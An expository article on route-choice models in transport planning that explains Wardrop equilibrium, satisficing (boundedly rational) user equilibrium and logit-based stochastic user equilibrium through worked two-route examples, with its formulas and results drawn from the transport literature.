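# Satisficing and Stochastic User Equilibrium as Boundedly Rational Alternatives to Wardrop Equilibrium

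## Route choice, congestion and Wardrop equilibrium

Wardrop equilibrium is the standard prediction of how traffic spreads over a congested road network. It is a flow pattern in which every used route between an origin and a destination has the same cost and no unused route has a lower one. The British road researcher John Glen Wardrop stated the idea in 1952, and transport planners still use it to forecast how a new road or a toll will affect traffic. It is usually interpreted as describing drivers who know every travel time and always choose the best route. Two weaker models each relax one of these assumptions. In satisficing user equilibrium, drivers accept any route that is good enough. In stochastic user equilibrium, drivers choose the route they think has the lowest cost, but they misperceive the costs.

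### The routing game

A road network consists of nodes, which usually represent intersections, and directed links, which represent the road segments between them. An origin-destination pair is a starting point and an end point between which a fixed number of travelers must choose routes. A route is a chain of links from the origin to the destination. Route flow is the number of travelers who take a given route, and link flow is the number who use a given link, summed over all the routes that include it.

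Every link has a cost that rises with its flow, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links. Cost usually means travel time, but Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) note in *Transportation Network Analysis* that it can also be based on other criteria that add up along the route, such as tolls. The scenic quality of a drive may not add up in this way. The most popular cost function, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, multiplies the travel time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15(flow/capacity)⁴. Congestion therefore adds less than 1 percent to the travel time at half capacity, 15 percent at capacity and 240 percent at twice capacity.

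The basic model also treats traffic as a fluid, so a route may carry 12.5 vehicles, but this matters little on roads with thousands of cars. A more serious simplification is that conditions are steady over the period of analysis, such as a morning peak, when in fact queues build up and dissolve within any rush hour.

Route choice is a game because each traveler's travel cost depends on the routes others choose. Route choices determine link flows, which determine travel costs, which in turn affect route choices. A forecast must therefore be self-consistent, meaning that the predicted choices produce the same costs that lead travelers to make them.

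The smallest interesting case has one origin, one destination and two routes, each a single link. Suppose that 15 travelers make the trip. If x₁ of them take route 1 and x₂ take route 2, the costs in minutes are

c₁ = 10 + x₁ and c₂ = 15 + x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 15.

Route 1 is faster when both routes are empty, but if everyone chooses it, the trip takes 25 minutes, while the empty route 2 would take 15.

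### Wardrop's principle

To judge a planned road improvement, engineers in Wardrop's day surveyed origins and destinations, assumed rather arbitrary speeds on the new road, and assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, objected that speed depends on flow, so reassigning traffic changes the speeds on which the assignment was based. He proposed two criteria for dividing traffic among routes. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal" and less than the time a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible.

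Wardrop thought the first criterion was quite likely in practice, because one might assume that traffic settles into a state in which no driver can shorten their journey by changing route. He gave little other behavioral argument. He added that the state of the roads and the comfort of driving also influence drivers, but set these aside as difficult to allow for.

As a condition on flows, the principle reads as follows. Let fₖ be the flow on route k and cₖ(f) its cost when the route flows are f. Then f is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for every route k of every origin-destination pair,

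fₖ > 0 implies cₖ(f) = the minimum of cⱼ(f) over all routes j of the same pair.

This is slightly weaker than Wardrop's wording, since it lets an unused route tie with the used ones.

In the example both routes carry traffic, so their costs must be equal. Solving 10 + x₁ = 15 + x₂ together with x₁ + x₂ = 15 gives x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 5, and both routes cost 20. No other split of the 15 travelers is an equilibrium. With 12 on route 1 and 3 on route 2, for example, the costs are 22 and 18, and anyone on route 1 would gain by moving. Only used routes must have equal costs. If 4 people made the trip, all of them would take route 1 at a cost of 14, because route 2 would cost 15 even when empty.

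Under the second criterion, which minimizes the average journey time, 8.75 travelers take route 1 and 6.25 take route 2, with journey times of 18.75 and 21.25 minutes. The average falls from 20 minutes to about 19.8, but travelers on route 2 could each save more than two minutes by switching, so the pattern would not last if people choose the fastest route for themselves. The difference between the two criteria was also small in Wardrop's three-route example.

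### The Beckmann potential and the variational inequality

With two routes one can guess which are in use and solve for equal costs. On a city network that is hopeless, and the theory needs a form that a computer can handle. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, supplied one by turning the search for an equilibrium into a minimization problem. The function to minimize, now called the Beckmann potential, is the sum over links of the area under each cost curve up to the current flow:

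B(x) = Σₐ ∫ tₐ(s) ds,

where tₐ is the cost function of link a and the integral runs from 0 to the link flow xₐ. If costs are separable, meaning that each link's cost depends on its own flow alone, and nondecreasing, the minimizers of B are exactly the Wardrop equilibria.

Adding a little traffic to a route raises the flow on each of its links, so B grows at a rate equal to the sum of those links' costs, which is the cost of the route. Moving a small amount of traffic from a route that costs 22 to one that costs 18 therefore lowers B by about 4 per traveler moved. At a minimum of B, no traffic can be moved to a lower-cost route, which is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, any flow that meets this condition minimizes B, because B is convex and a point from which no small shift lowers it is a global minimum.

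For the two routes, B = 10x₁ + x₁²/2 + 15x₂ + x₂²/2. Substituting x₂ = 15 − x₁ turns this into

B = (x₁ − 10)² + 237.5,

a parabola with its lowest point at x₁ = 10. Its slope, 2(x₁ − 10), is the cost of route 1 minus the cost of route 2.

The potential, B, differs from the total time that people spend on the road, which at equilibrium is 15 × 20 = 300. Boyles and colleagues compare B to potential energy in physics. Travelers drift away from slower routes much as a ball rolls downhill, and equilibrium is the bottom of the valley. They explicitly call this an analogy. Drivers aren't trying to minimize B, but the function is useful because its minimum is at the equilibrium.

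A second formulation, the variational inequality, does without a potential. A feasible pattern f is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

Σₖ cₖ(f)(gₖ − fₖ) ≥ 0 for every feasible pattern of route flows g.

In words: freeze all costs at the values they take under f, then reassign travelers in any way you like, and the total bill will not fall. The proof is short. If some reassignment does lower the bill at frozen costs, at least one traveler must have moved to a cheaper route, so f had someone on a route that was not the cheapest. Conversely, if f has travelers on a route that is not the cheapest, moving a few of them to the cheapest one lowers the bill. In the example the pattern (10, 5) has frozen costs of 20 and 20, and every reassignment costs 300. The pattern (12, 3) has frozen costs of 22 and 18 and a bill of 318, which drops to 270 if everyone goes to route 2. (Nobody would pay 18 there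 once all 15 arrived, of course. The test concerns only whether f leaves anyone a reason to move.)

The variational inequality still characterizes the equilibrium when links affect each other asymmetrically. For example, cars turning across oncoming traffic wait for it but barely delay it, so the oncoming flow affects travel time on the turning link much more than the reverse. Takalloo and Kwon (2019), in *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria*, explain that a minimization problem of Beckmann's type exists when these effects are symmetric but generally not when they are asymmetric.

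### Unique link flows, many route flows

Continuous link costs guarantee that at least one equilibrium exists. If costs are also separable and strictly increasing, the equilibrium link flows are unique. The area under each link's cost curve is then a strictly convex function of that link's flow, so the sum of these areas, B, is strictly convex in the link flows. A strictly convex function on a convex set cannot have two minimizers, because its value halfway between them would be lower than at either one.

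This argument does not carry over to route flows. The function B depends on them only through link flows, and many combinations of route flows can produce the same link flows. In the two-route example, route flows and link flows are the same because each route is a single link. They differ in a network made of two copies of that example joined end to end. The 15 travelers choose between links A and B in the first half of the trip and between C and D in the second. A and C cost 10 + x, and B and D cost 15 + x. In equilibrium, A and C carry 10 travelers each, B and D carry 5 each, and all four routes cost 40. Ten people might take A then C and five B then D, or five might take A then C, five A then D and five B then C. Both patterns satisfy Wardrop's condition, and so does any mixture of them.

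Real networks have this property on a huge scale because they have far more routes than links. IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* cites practical networks with more than ten thousand nodes and links and more than a billion used routes.

Planners often need only link flows, but they need route flows to learn which neighborhoods a new bridge serves or how many cars on a road still have cold engines, which pollute more. Wardrop's principle does not by itself determine route flows, so planners commonly add a rule that selects the route flows that would be most likely if travelers chose independently among equally good routes. In the doubled network, this means that the travelers on A and those on B split between C and D in the same proportion, two to one. Boyles and colleagues report little or no research that directly validates this rule.

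### Perfect and bounded rationality

The equilibrium condition describes only flows and costs, but its textbook derivation depends on assumptions about drivers' preferences and knowledge. Boyles and colleagues assume that each driver wants the path with the least travel time and has perfect knowledge of link travel times. Under the first assumption, a driver would leave a route for one that is even a nanosecond faster. They defend the second for commuters, who make the same trip daily and learn its delays, but call it a poor assumption for tourists in a national park.

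The list of demands most often quoted comes from Yosef Sheffi's 1985 textbook on urban networks. As Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, relate it, Wardrop equilibrium implies that

- motorists have full information, and so know the travel time on every possible route;
- they consistently make the correct decision about which route to take;
- they are identical in their behavior.

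Some early theorists assumed a less deliberate driver. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, modeled road users as minimizing a cost made up of money, time, risk and the nuisance of congestion, and as taking traffic conditions as given, since one car hardly changes them. They allowed that a driver may be unaware of the values he places on these things, so long as his choices are consistent. This requires less self-awareness of drivers but keeps the same standard of choice, because consistent minimizers still choose the lowest-cost route.

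In 1955, Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* questioned the "economic man" of standard theory, who has ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and the skill to calculate which action ranks highest on them. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man with a decision-maker whose rationality fits the information and computing power that people have.

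One of Simon's simplifications was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and count any higher price as satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time and he must answer each before seeing the next, he cannot compare them all and pick the best. The threshold is his aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. Such a rule can greatly reduce the search in chess. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but that a player who looks only for clearly won positions could manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

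Simon called the general idea bounded rationality, which *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's cognitive limitations, "limitations of both knowledge and computational capacity". Models of route choice use the idea in two senses. In the first, travelers limit what they aim for. They stop looking once a route is good enough, and the extra cost they tolerate over the lowest-cost route is their indifference band. In the second, travelers have limited knowledge. They want the lowest-cost route but choose by perceived costs that contain errors. Either limit can occur without the other. A driver whose phone displays exact travel times may still not bother to save two minutes, while a driver who wants to save every second may be wrong about which road is faster.

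Transport researchers often reserve the phrase "boundedly rational user equilibrium" for the first sense. Takalloo and Kwon think it should cover a broader class of models, and call the narrower concept satisficing user equilibrium.

Each of these models relaxes the equilibrium condition, and so allows or predicts flow patterns that Wardrop's principle rules out. That is sensible if the principle requires perfect rationality. But the textbook derivation shows only that full information and faultless choice are sufficient for Wardrop equilibrium, not that they are necessary. Could 15 travelers who settle for less than the best, or who never learn the exact costs, still split 10 and 5? If so, could we explain the split without making them perfectly rational at the last step?

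## Equilibria of travelers who accept good-enough routes

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word for stopping at the first option that meets one's aspiration level, as the house seller does. Simon later described such an option as "not guaranteed to be either unique or in any sense the best" (quoted in Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026, *Satisficing Equilibrium*). People lower their aspiration level when nothing acceptable turns up, and Simon thought that these adjustments "tend to guarantee the existence of satisfactory solutions" (quoted in Di, 2014, *Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium*).

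Whether a route is good enough depends on how many others take it. An equilibrium of satisficers is therefore a flow pattern in which everyone's route is good enough, given the routes everyone else takes.

### The indifference band

Mahmassani and Chang (1987) brought this idea into transport research in *On Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium in Transportation Systems*. They defined the equilibrium as a state in which all users are satisfied with their current travel choices, and first studied it in an idealized commute through a single bottleneck, where commuters choose departure times rather than routes. In Di's survey of such models, a commuter keeps the same departure time unless the schedule delay, the gap between actual and desired arrival times, exceeds a threshold. Mahmassani and Chang gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists and found that its flows are generally not unique,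 which makes them hard to forecast.

On a network the threshold applies to the cost of a route. A flow pattern f is a satisficing user equilibrium with indifference band ε ≥ 0 if, for every route k of every origin-destination pair,

fₖ > 0 implies cₖ(f) ≤ ε + the minimum of cⱼ(f) over all routes j of the same pair.

The ε is the only change from Wardrop's condition. It may differ between origin-destination pairs but is the same for all travelers within a pair. A multiplicative version replaces the right-hand side with (1 + κ) times the minimum. With κ = 0.1, travelers tolerate up to 2 extra minutes on a 20-minute trip and up to 12 on a two-hour trip. Transport researchers usually use the additive form, while computer scientists study the multiplicative form as approximate Nash equilibrium.

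In the example with 15 travelers and two routes, the travel time on route 1 minus the travel time on route 2 is 2(x₁ − 10). With ε = 2, the travel times can differ by up to 2 minutes in either direction, so every x₁ from 9 to 11 is an equilibrium. Routes 1 and 2 take 19 and 21 minutes when x₁ = 9, and 21 and 19 minutes when x₁ = 11. The multiplicative version with κ = 0.1 gives nearly the same range, from about 9.05 to 10.95.

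Total travel time is 297 minutes at x₁ = 9 and 307 at x₁ = 11, compared with 300 at Wardrop equilibrium, so satisficing can either lower or raise the total. Wardrop equilibrium puts 10 travelers on route 1, more than the 8.75 that would minimize total time, so a traveler who accepts the slower route 2 reduces the others' combined travel time.

The faster route can go unused if the band is wide. With ε = 10, all 15 travelers could take route 1 and spend 25 minutes each, even though route 2 is empty and takes only 15.

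### The set of equilibria

Every Wardrop equilibrium also satisfies the weaker satisficing condition, so continuous link costs guarantee at least one satisficing equilibrium for any ε. But satisficing equilibria need not be unique, even in their link flows.

Di, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Boundedly rational user equilibria (BRUE)*, worked out how to compute one equilibrium and then how to construct them all. For the first task they used a complementarity problem, in which at least one of two nonnegative quantities must be zero. Wardrop's condition already has this form: on every route, either the flow is zero or the excess of its cost over the minimum is zero. To allow for the band, they add a slack ρₖ between 0 and ε to the cost of each route. For each origin-destination pair, the problem is to find flows that add up to the number of travelers, and a number π, such that on every route

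fₖ ≥ 0, cₖ(f) + ρₖ − π ≥ 0, and fₖ × (cₖ(f) + ρₖ − π) = 0.

A pattern is a satisficing equilibrium exactly when it solves this problem for some choice of slacks. In any solution, a used route k costs π − ρₖ, which is at most π. For every route j, π is at most cⱼ + ρⱼ, and therefore at most cⱼ + ε. So a used route costs at most ε more than any other route. For the converse, take a satisficing equilibrium and let π be the minimum cost plus ε. Let each route's slack be π minus its cost, or zero if the route costs more than π. In the pattern (11, 4), where the costs are 21 and 19, this gives π = 21 and slacks of 0 and 2.

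Every satisficing equilibrium is the Wardrop equilibrium of a network with a fictitious surcharge of at most ε on each route. Solving for the equilibrium with one set of surcharges gives one flow pattern, and a different set may give another.

To construct the whole set, Di and colleagues first determine which routes can carry traffic. Widening the band never makes an acceptable route unacceptable, and there are finitely many routes, so the set of acceptable routes grows in jumps at critical values of ε. Suppose the example has a third route, a detour that takes 22 minutes regardless of traffic. Nobody takes it at Wardrop equilibrium, where the other two routes take 20 minutes. Its critical value is 2, and with any wider band some travelers may use it.

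On networks where routes share links, a route can become acceptable at a smaller ε than its cost at Wardrop equilibrium suggests. In one of Di's examples, three of the four routes are used at Wardrop equilibrium and cost 92 each, while the fourth costs 104, a gap of 12. Yet the fourth route becomes acceptable at ε = 6.5, because satisficers can distribute themselves so that the first three routes cost 96.5, 96.5 and 103, and the fourth also costs 103. Finding each critical value therefore requires minimizing ε, subject to the flows being an equilibrium and some traffic using a route outside the current acceptable set.

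Given the acceptable routes, the equilibria are all the ways of distributing travelers over them that keep every used route within the band. Di shows that this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded. It is bounded because the number of travelers is fixed. It is closed because a sequence of equilibria can only converge to another equilibrium. Any route used in the limit is also used, and therefore within the band, in the equilibria close to that limit. Compactness guarantees that a best and a worst equilibrium exist.

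The set of equilibria is generally not convex, so a pattern halfway between two equilibria may not be one. The three-route network with ε = 3 shows why.

| Travelers on routes 1, 2 and 3 | Costs in minutes | Equilibrium with ε = 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5, 6.5, 0 | 18.5, 21.5, 22 | Yes, since nobody uses the detour |
| 9, 4, 2 | 19, 19, 22 | Yes |
| 8.75, 5.25, 1 (halfway) | 18.75, 20.25, 22 | No, the detour is 3.25 minutes slower than route 1 |

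A route's cost has to be acceptable only if someone uses the route. On a plot, the equilibria that use the detour fill a triangle, and those that leave it empty form a line that runs along the triangle's base and extends past it at both ends. Di proves that with linear costs the set of equilibria always consists of convex pieces like these, joined together. The whole set may not be convex, so a planner who averages two possible forecasts may get one that is not an equilibrium.

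One way to shrink the set of equilibria is to require that acceptable routes be used. *Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium with Restricted Unused Routes* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2016) requires some traffic on every route whose travel time is less than the minimum plus the band. This rule excludes many flow patterns, sometimes including the Wardrop equilibrium. In the three-route network with ε = 3, it excludes the Wardrop equilibrium because that pattern leaves the 22-minute detour empty, although the detour is only 2 minutes slower than the other routes.

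In dynamic models, where travelers choose a departure time as well as a route, tolerance is more useful for proving that an equilibrium exists. Han, Szeto and Friesz (2015), in *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium*, prove that satisficing equilibria exist under weaker conditions than exact equilibria require. They also let the tolerance vary with the route and its traffic, since a driver may accept more delay on a scenic or familiar road.

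### Best and worst cases

Because the model predicts a range of flow patterns, researchers usually report its ends. Lou, Yin and Lawphongpanich (2010), in *Robust congestion pricing under boundedly rational user equilibrium*, posed the problems of finding the best- and worst-performing equilibria. They also gave a link-based version of the equilibrium that is more restrictive than the route-based one above.

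In the two-route example, the worst equilibrium has a total travel time of 300 + 2.5ε + ε²/2 minutes for bands of up to 10 minutes. The best has 300 − 2.5ε + ε²/2 until ε reaches 2.5, when the band first includes the split that minimizes total time, 8.75 and 6.25. The best total then stays at about 296.9. Both totals change continuously as the band widens, and *The Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* (2018) proves that this is true in general. This is reassuring because planners can only estimate ε, and a small error in the estimate will not change the forecast much.

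A planner can sometimes judge a policy from the range of possible equilibria. Suppose the planner charges a toll on route 1 that drivers regard as equivalent to 2.5 minutes. The Wardrop equilibrium moves to x₁ = 8.75. With ε = 2, the satisficing equilibria run from 7.75 to 9.75, and total travel time lies between 296.9 and 298.9 minutes. Even the highest total is below the 300 minutes of the untolled Wardrop equilibrium. Lou and colleagues call pricing robust when it performs well even in such worst cases.

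New roads are harder to judge. Di studied the Braess paradox, in which adding a road increases total travel time, and distinguished planners by their attitude to risk. A risk-averse planner compares the worst case with the new road to the best case without it, and sees a paradox if the first is higher. Almost any project fails this test. The two-route network with ε = 2 has a worst case of 307 and a best case of 297, so even a road that no one could use would count as a paradox. The comparison confuses the effect of the road with the width of the range. Under Di's stricter definition, the paradox occurs only if the best case with the road is worse than the worst case without it. This avoids the confusion but leaves many projects undecided.

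### The price of satisficing

To measure how much time satisficing can waste, Takalloo and Kwon define the price of satisficing as the total travel time of the worst satisficing equilibrium divided by that of the Wardrop equilibrium. In the two-route example with ε = 2, it is 307/300, or about 1.02.

Their general result uses the multiplicative band and link costs that are polynomials in flow with nonnegative coefficients. If the highest power is n, the price of satisficing is at most

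(1 + κ)ⁿ⁺¹,

under conditions explained below. Some networks reach this value. Imagine five towns on a ring of narrow roads, where the cost of each road equals its traffic in both directions combined, so n = 1. From each town, one unit of traffic travels to the town three roads away clockwise, which is also two roads away counterclockwise. If everyone goes the short way, each road carries 2 units and each trip costs 2 × 2 = 4. This is a Wardrop equilibrium. If everyone goes the long way, each road carries 3 units and each trip costs 3 × 3 = 9. Someone who turned around would still pay 2 × 3 = 6, because the roads are full of other people going the long way. Travelers with κ = 0.5 accept 9 when they could have 6, so this too is an equilibrium. They tolerate a trip 50 percent above the best available, and end up with one 125 percent above what it would cost if they all chose the short way.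 The ratio, 9/4, is exactly 1.5².

The bound follows from earlier work on approximate Nash equilibria when the tolerance κ is at least 1 for linear costs, or at least about 0.5 for costs that rise with the fourth power of flow, as in the Bureau of Public Roads function. For smaller tolerances, the earlier work gives only a looser bound. With linear costs and κ = 0.5, it puts the worst case over all networks at no more than 2.4, while the ring shows that it is at least 2.25. Takalloo and Kwon prove the tighter formula for small κ if route costs respond strongly enough to changes in flow. The formula may hold without this condition. On two identical routes whose costs are proportional to flow, the condition holds only up to κ of about 0.21, but the price of satisficing stays below the formula's value for every κ.

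For κ = 0.1 and fourth-power travel-time functions, the formula allows total travel time to rise by 61 percent. Takalloo and Kwon searched for bad equilibria on two standard test networks, including a model of Sioux Falls with 24 nodes and 76 links, and found much smaller increases. They concluded that the bound is too large to be of practical use on realistic networks. Their search may have missed the worst patterns, since it covered only some of the satisficing equilibria and used a method that can stop at a local optimum. The true worst case on these networks therefore lies between the increases they found and the formula's bound.

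### Does a satisficer need to know the best route?

The indifference band is measured from the travel time of the fastest route. Taken literally, this means that a driver who checks whether her route is within 2 minutes of the fastest must know how long the fastest takes, but Simon introduced satisficing for people who lack that kind of knowledge. Di accepts this implication and assumes that travelers perceive travel times accurately but keep their routes out of inertia, like the Minneapolis commuters who did not return to a rebuilt bridge. Under this assumption, it is doubtful that the drivers are boundedly rational, because if changing routes takes effort worth 2 minutes, a fully rational driver would also keep her route when switching would save less than that.

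A more modest interpretation is that drivers notice large savings and overlook small ones. A driver whose route is within the band then doesn't need to know about the others. But a driver whose route is outside it must still discover that a much faster one exists, so the model rules out a commuter who has tried two routes, settled on one, and never heard of a third that would save 15 minutes.

Simon's own aspiration level is absolute. A driver who is content with any trip of up to 22 minutes only has to time the trip. The schedule-delay threshold in the bottleneck model is similar, since a commuter can tell how late she is without knowing how other departure times would have turned out. If all 15 travelers in the two-route example have this aspiration, every x₁ from 8 to 12 satisfies them. At 12, the costs are 22 and 18 minutes, but travelers on the slower route are still satisfied and may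 not know that the other route is 4 minutes faster.

The drawback is that an absolute standard may be unattainable. If the travelers insist on 20 minutes, only the Wardrop split satisfies them, and if they insist on 19, no split does. With 25 travelers instead of 15, trips take 25 minutes at the Wardrop equilibrium, and no split satisfies people who want 22. They would have to lower their aspirations, as Simon expected, and a complete model would have to describe how they do it. The indifference band avoids this problem because it moves with traffic, but it ties each driver's standard to a travel time she may not know.

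Pradelski and Tarbush measure "good enough" by rank instead. In their satisficing equilibrium, each player i chooses one of her top kᵢ actions, given what the others do. If kᵢ = 1 for everyone, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomizes and none can do better by switching actions. If kᵢ = 2, player i may also choose her second-best action.

A player needs little knowledge to meet this standard. If she has m options, examines only m − k + 1 of them and takes the best, she has left out k − 1, so at most k − 1 options can be better than hers. Her choice is therefore in her top k, though she may not know its rank and may believe it is the best. She can't be sure that her choice is within an indifference band if she leaves out even one route, because that route could be faster by any amount.

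Rank, however, ignores how much time is at stake. With only two routes, every split is a top-2 equilibrium. In the three-route network, suppose 12 travelers take route 1, 3 take the detour and none take route 2. Route 1 and the detour then each take 22 minutes and route 2 takes 15, so everyone is on a second-best route and loses 7 minutes. The two standards also disagree in a game discussed by Pradelski and Tarbush. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 for asking exactly one less than the other. If both ask for 20, each is playing her second-best action but forgoes 19 shekels. Pradelski and Tarbush's definition with k = 2 therefore includes this outcome, while a band of less than 18 shekels permits only low requests. In an experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, however, people tended to make high requests.

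A top-k equilibrium need not exist. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that if no player has more options than there are players, there is a game of that size in which someone is always playing her worst option, so no equilibrium exists even if players accept anything better. Such games are rare. As the number of players grows, an exponentially shrinking share of games lack an equilibrium in which one player chooses her best or second-best action and all others choose their best. By comparison, only about 63 percent of games have a pure Nash equilibrium.

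These shares count every possible combination of preferences equally, but drivers' preferences over routes are hardly random. When all drivers rank routes by the same congestion costs, the game has a potential function much like Beckmann's, so a pure Nash equilibrium already exists. Another of their theorems covers players whose preferences differ somewhat. If each player's ranking of her options departs from a common ordering of outcomes by only a limited number of places, there is an equilibrium with correspondingly small k. Their example is a set of firms that all prefer production processes with uncongested inputs but, when congestion is equal, each like to share a process with a particular competitor. A pure Nash equilibrium may not exist in this case, but there is always an outcome in which every firm uses its best or second-best process.

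## Equilibria of travelers who misperceive travel times

A driver looking for the fastest route may still take a slower one because she misjudges travel times. In 1971 Robert Dial published an algorithm that spreads traffic over several routes, with more on the shorter ones, but it took travel times as given and so did not describe an equilibrium. *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment* (Daganzo and Sheffi, 1977) extended Wardrop's condition to define a stochastic user equilibrium, in which "no traveler believes he can improve his travel time by unilaterally changing routes" (quoted in Li et al.).

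Daganzo and Sheffi also objected on practical grounds that if everyone is assumed to take the shortest route, forecasts can be unreasonably sensitive to small changes in the data, especially where there is little congestion. Suppose a planner measures the travel times on two empty roads as 20 and 20.1 minutes. The model sends all traffic down the first road, but if the planner has underestimated its time by slightly more than 0.1 minutes, the model should send all traffic down the second.

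### From perceived costs to flows

The model starts from the true cost cₖ of each route. A traveler perceives the cost as

Cₖ = cₖ + eₖ,

where the error eₖ is random, differs from one traveler to the next and is zero on average. She takes the route with the lowest perceived cost. The probability that she takes route k is therefore

Pₖ(c) = the probability that Cₖ ≤ Cⱼ for every route j of the same origin-destination pair.

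If d people make the trip, d × Pₖ(c) of them take route k. (A small group of drivers would scatter around this average, but the model treats traffic as a fluid.) The true costs in turn depend on the flows, so a flow pattern f is a stochastic user equilibrium if, for every route k,

fₖ = d × Pₖ(c(f)).

Mathematicians call such a self-consistent pattern a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one exists if link costs are continuous and the errors have a continuous distribution. Boyles and colleagues note that the proof is much easier than for Wardrop equilibrium, where nothing specifies how travelers divide among routes that tie. With continuous errors, the chance that two routes seem exactly equal is zero.

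The definition doesn't restrict the shape of the errors, so it permits almost any traffic pattern. In the example with 15 travelers, c₁ = 10 + x₁ and c₂ = 15 + x₂, suppose 3 people take route 1 and 12 take route 2. The true times are then 13 and 27 minutes. Suppose also that everyone knows route 1 takes 13 minutes, but four in five travelers think route 2 takes 12 minutes and the rest think it takes 87. These errors average zero, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 87 = 27. Twelve people take route 2, believing it saves them a minute, and three avoid it. Nobody believes switching would help, although most could save 14 minutes. The theory makes a definite prediction only once the modeler specifies a distribution of errors.

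### The logit model

The usual choice is the logit model. It assumes that the errors on different routes are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The choice probabilities then have a simple formula:

Pₖ = exp(−θcₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−θcⱼ).

The dispersion parameter θ measures how sensitive choices are to cost, and a larger θ means smaller errors. With costs in minutes, the standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/θ minutes. The odds of choosing route 1 over route 2 are exp(θ(c₂ − c₁)), so a 5-minute advantage gives odds of 1.6 to 1 when θ = 0.1 and 148 to 1 when θ = 1.

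In the example, the cost difference c₁ − c₂ is 2(x₁ − 10), and the equilibrium condition becomes

x₁ = 15 / (1 + exp(2θ(x₁ − 10))).

With θ = 0.1, if travelers chose by the empty-road times of 10 and 15 minutes, 62 percent of them, or 9.3 people, would take route 1. But with 9.3 people on route 1, the times would be 19.3 and 20.7 minutes, and only 53 percent would choose it. At equilibrium, about 8.57 people take route 1, and the resulting travel times lead the same number to choose it.

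| θ | Standard deviation of errors | x₁ | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 minutes | 8.57 | 18.57 | 21.43 |
| 1 | 1.3 minutes | 9.70 | 19.70 | 20.30 |
| 10 | 8 seconds | 9.97 | 19.97 | 20.03 |

The two routes no longer take equal time. When θ = 0.1, more than six people choose route 2 believing it is faster, although it takes them almost 3 minutes longer than route 1 would.

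Errors of 13 minutes are large for a 20-minute trip, yet they shift fewer than two travelers from the Wardrop split of 10 on route 1 and 5 on route 2. Congestion limits the shift because travelers who take route 2 by mistake slow it down and speed up route 1, which makes route 1's advantage easier to notice. In this network, the mistakes even reduce total travel time, from 300 minutes at Wardrop equilibrium to 296.9 at θ = 0.1. If travelers chose at random, with 7.5 on each route, the total would again be 300.

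### Fisk's program

Fisk (1980), in *Some developments in equilibrium traffic assignment*, found a counterpart of the Beckmann potential for the logit model. Her program is to minimize

F(f) = B(x) + (1/θ) Σₖ fₖ ln fₖ

over all nonnegative route flows that add up to the number of travelers for each origin-destination pair. Here B is the Beckmann potential and x the link flows that f produces. The sum of fₖ ln fₖ is the negative of an entropy, a measure of how evenly traffic spreads over the routes. It is lowest when all routes of a pair carry the same flow, and its weight in F grows as the errors do.

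Adding a little traffic to route k raises B at the rate cₖ and the second term at the rate (ln fₖ + 1)/θ. At a minimum of F, the sum of these rates must be the same on every route of a pair, since otherwise shifting traffic from one route to another would lower F. So cₖ + (ln fₖ)/θ is the same on every route, and fₖ is therefore proportional to exp(−θcₖ), as the logit formula requires. In the example with θ = 0.1, cₖ + (ln fₖ)/θ is 40.05 on both routes: 18.57 + 10 ln 8.57 and 21.43 + 10 ln 6.43.

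The logarithm is also why every available route carries traffic. As fₖ falls to zero, ln fₖ falls without limit, so moving a small enough amount of traffic onto an empty route always lowers F, however slow the route is. If added to the network, the detour that takes 22 minutes regardless of traffic is empty at Wardrop equilibrium, but with θ = 1 it carries 0.66 travelers out of 15. A one-hour detour would also carry traffic, but only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ travelers.

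Because B is convex and each fₖ ln fₖ is strictly convex, F is strictly convex and the equilibrium route flows are unique, whereas Wardrop's condition generally determines only the link flows. In the network made of two copies of the example joined end to end, the logit model with θ = 0.1 puts 4.89 travelers on A then C, 3.67 on A then D, 3.67 on B then C, and 2.76 on B then D. Travelers on A and those on B divide between C and D in the same proportion, a rule that planners otherwise have to add separately.

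The modeler must also decide which routes travelers can choose. A city network has too many to list, and slow routes that matter little individually can together attract a lot of traffic. Boyles and colleagues describe two options that let a computer find the link flows without listing routes. The modeler can allow only routes on which every link leads farther from the origin, measured by travel times on empty roads so that the set of routes does not change with congestion. Or the modeler can allow every route, including those that circle a block several times. Li, Chen and Jin (2026) warn in *DiLLSUE* that when circular routes are allowed, the model can send traffic around in loops and may have no equilibrium. Removing the loops makes the model somewhat less accurate.

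### Overlapping routes

A more serious weakness of the logit model is its assumption of independent errors. Suppose that the last 2 minutes of route 2 run past a park, and drivers may pass it on either side. The two sides take the same time whatever the traffic, so the choice between them doesn't matter, but the model now has three routes. If travel times stay at their Wardrop values, each route takes 20 minutes, and two of them share the first 18. The logit model assigned half of the travelers to route 1 before the fork was added, but now it assigns a third to each route, and therefore two thirds to the road that leads to the park.

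The mistake also changes the equilibrium. A detail on the map lowers the flow on route 1 from 8.57 to 7.09 when θ = 0.1, but only from 9.70 to 9.40 when θ = 1. The flaw therefore matters most when the assumed errors are large.

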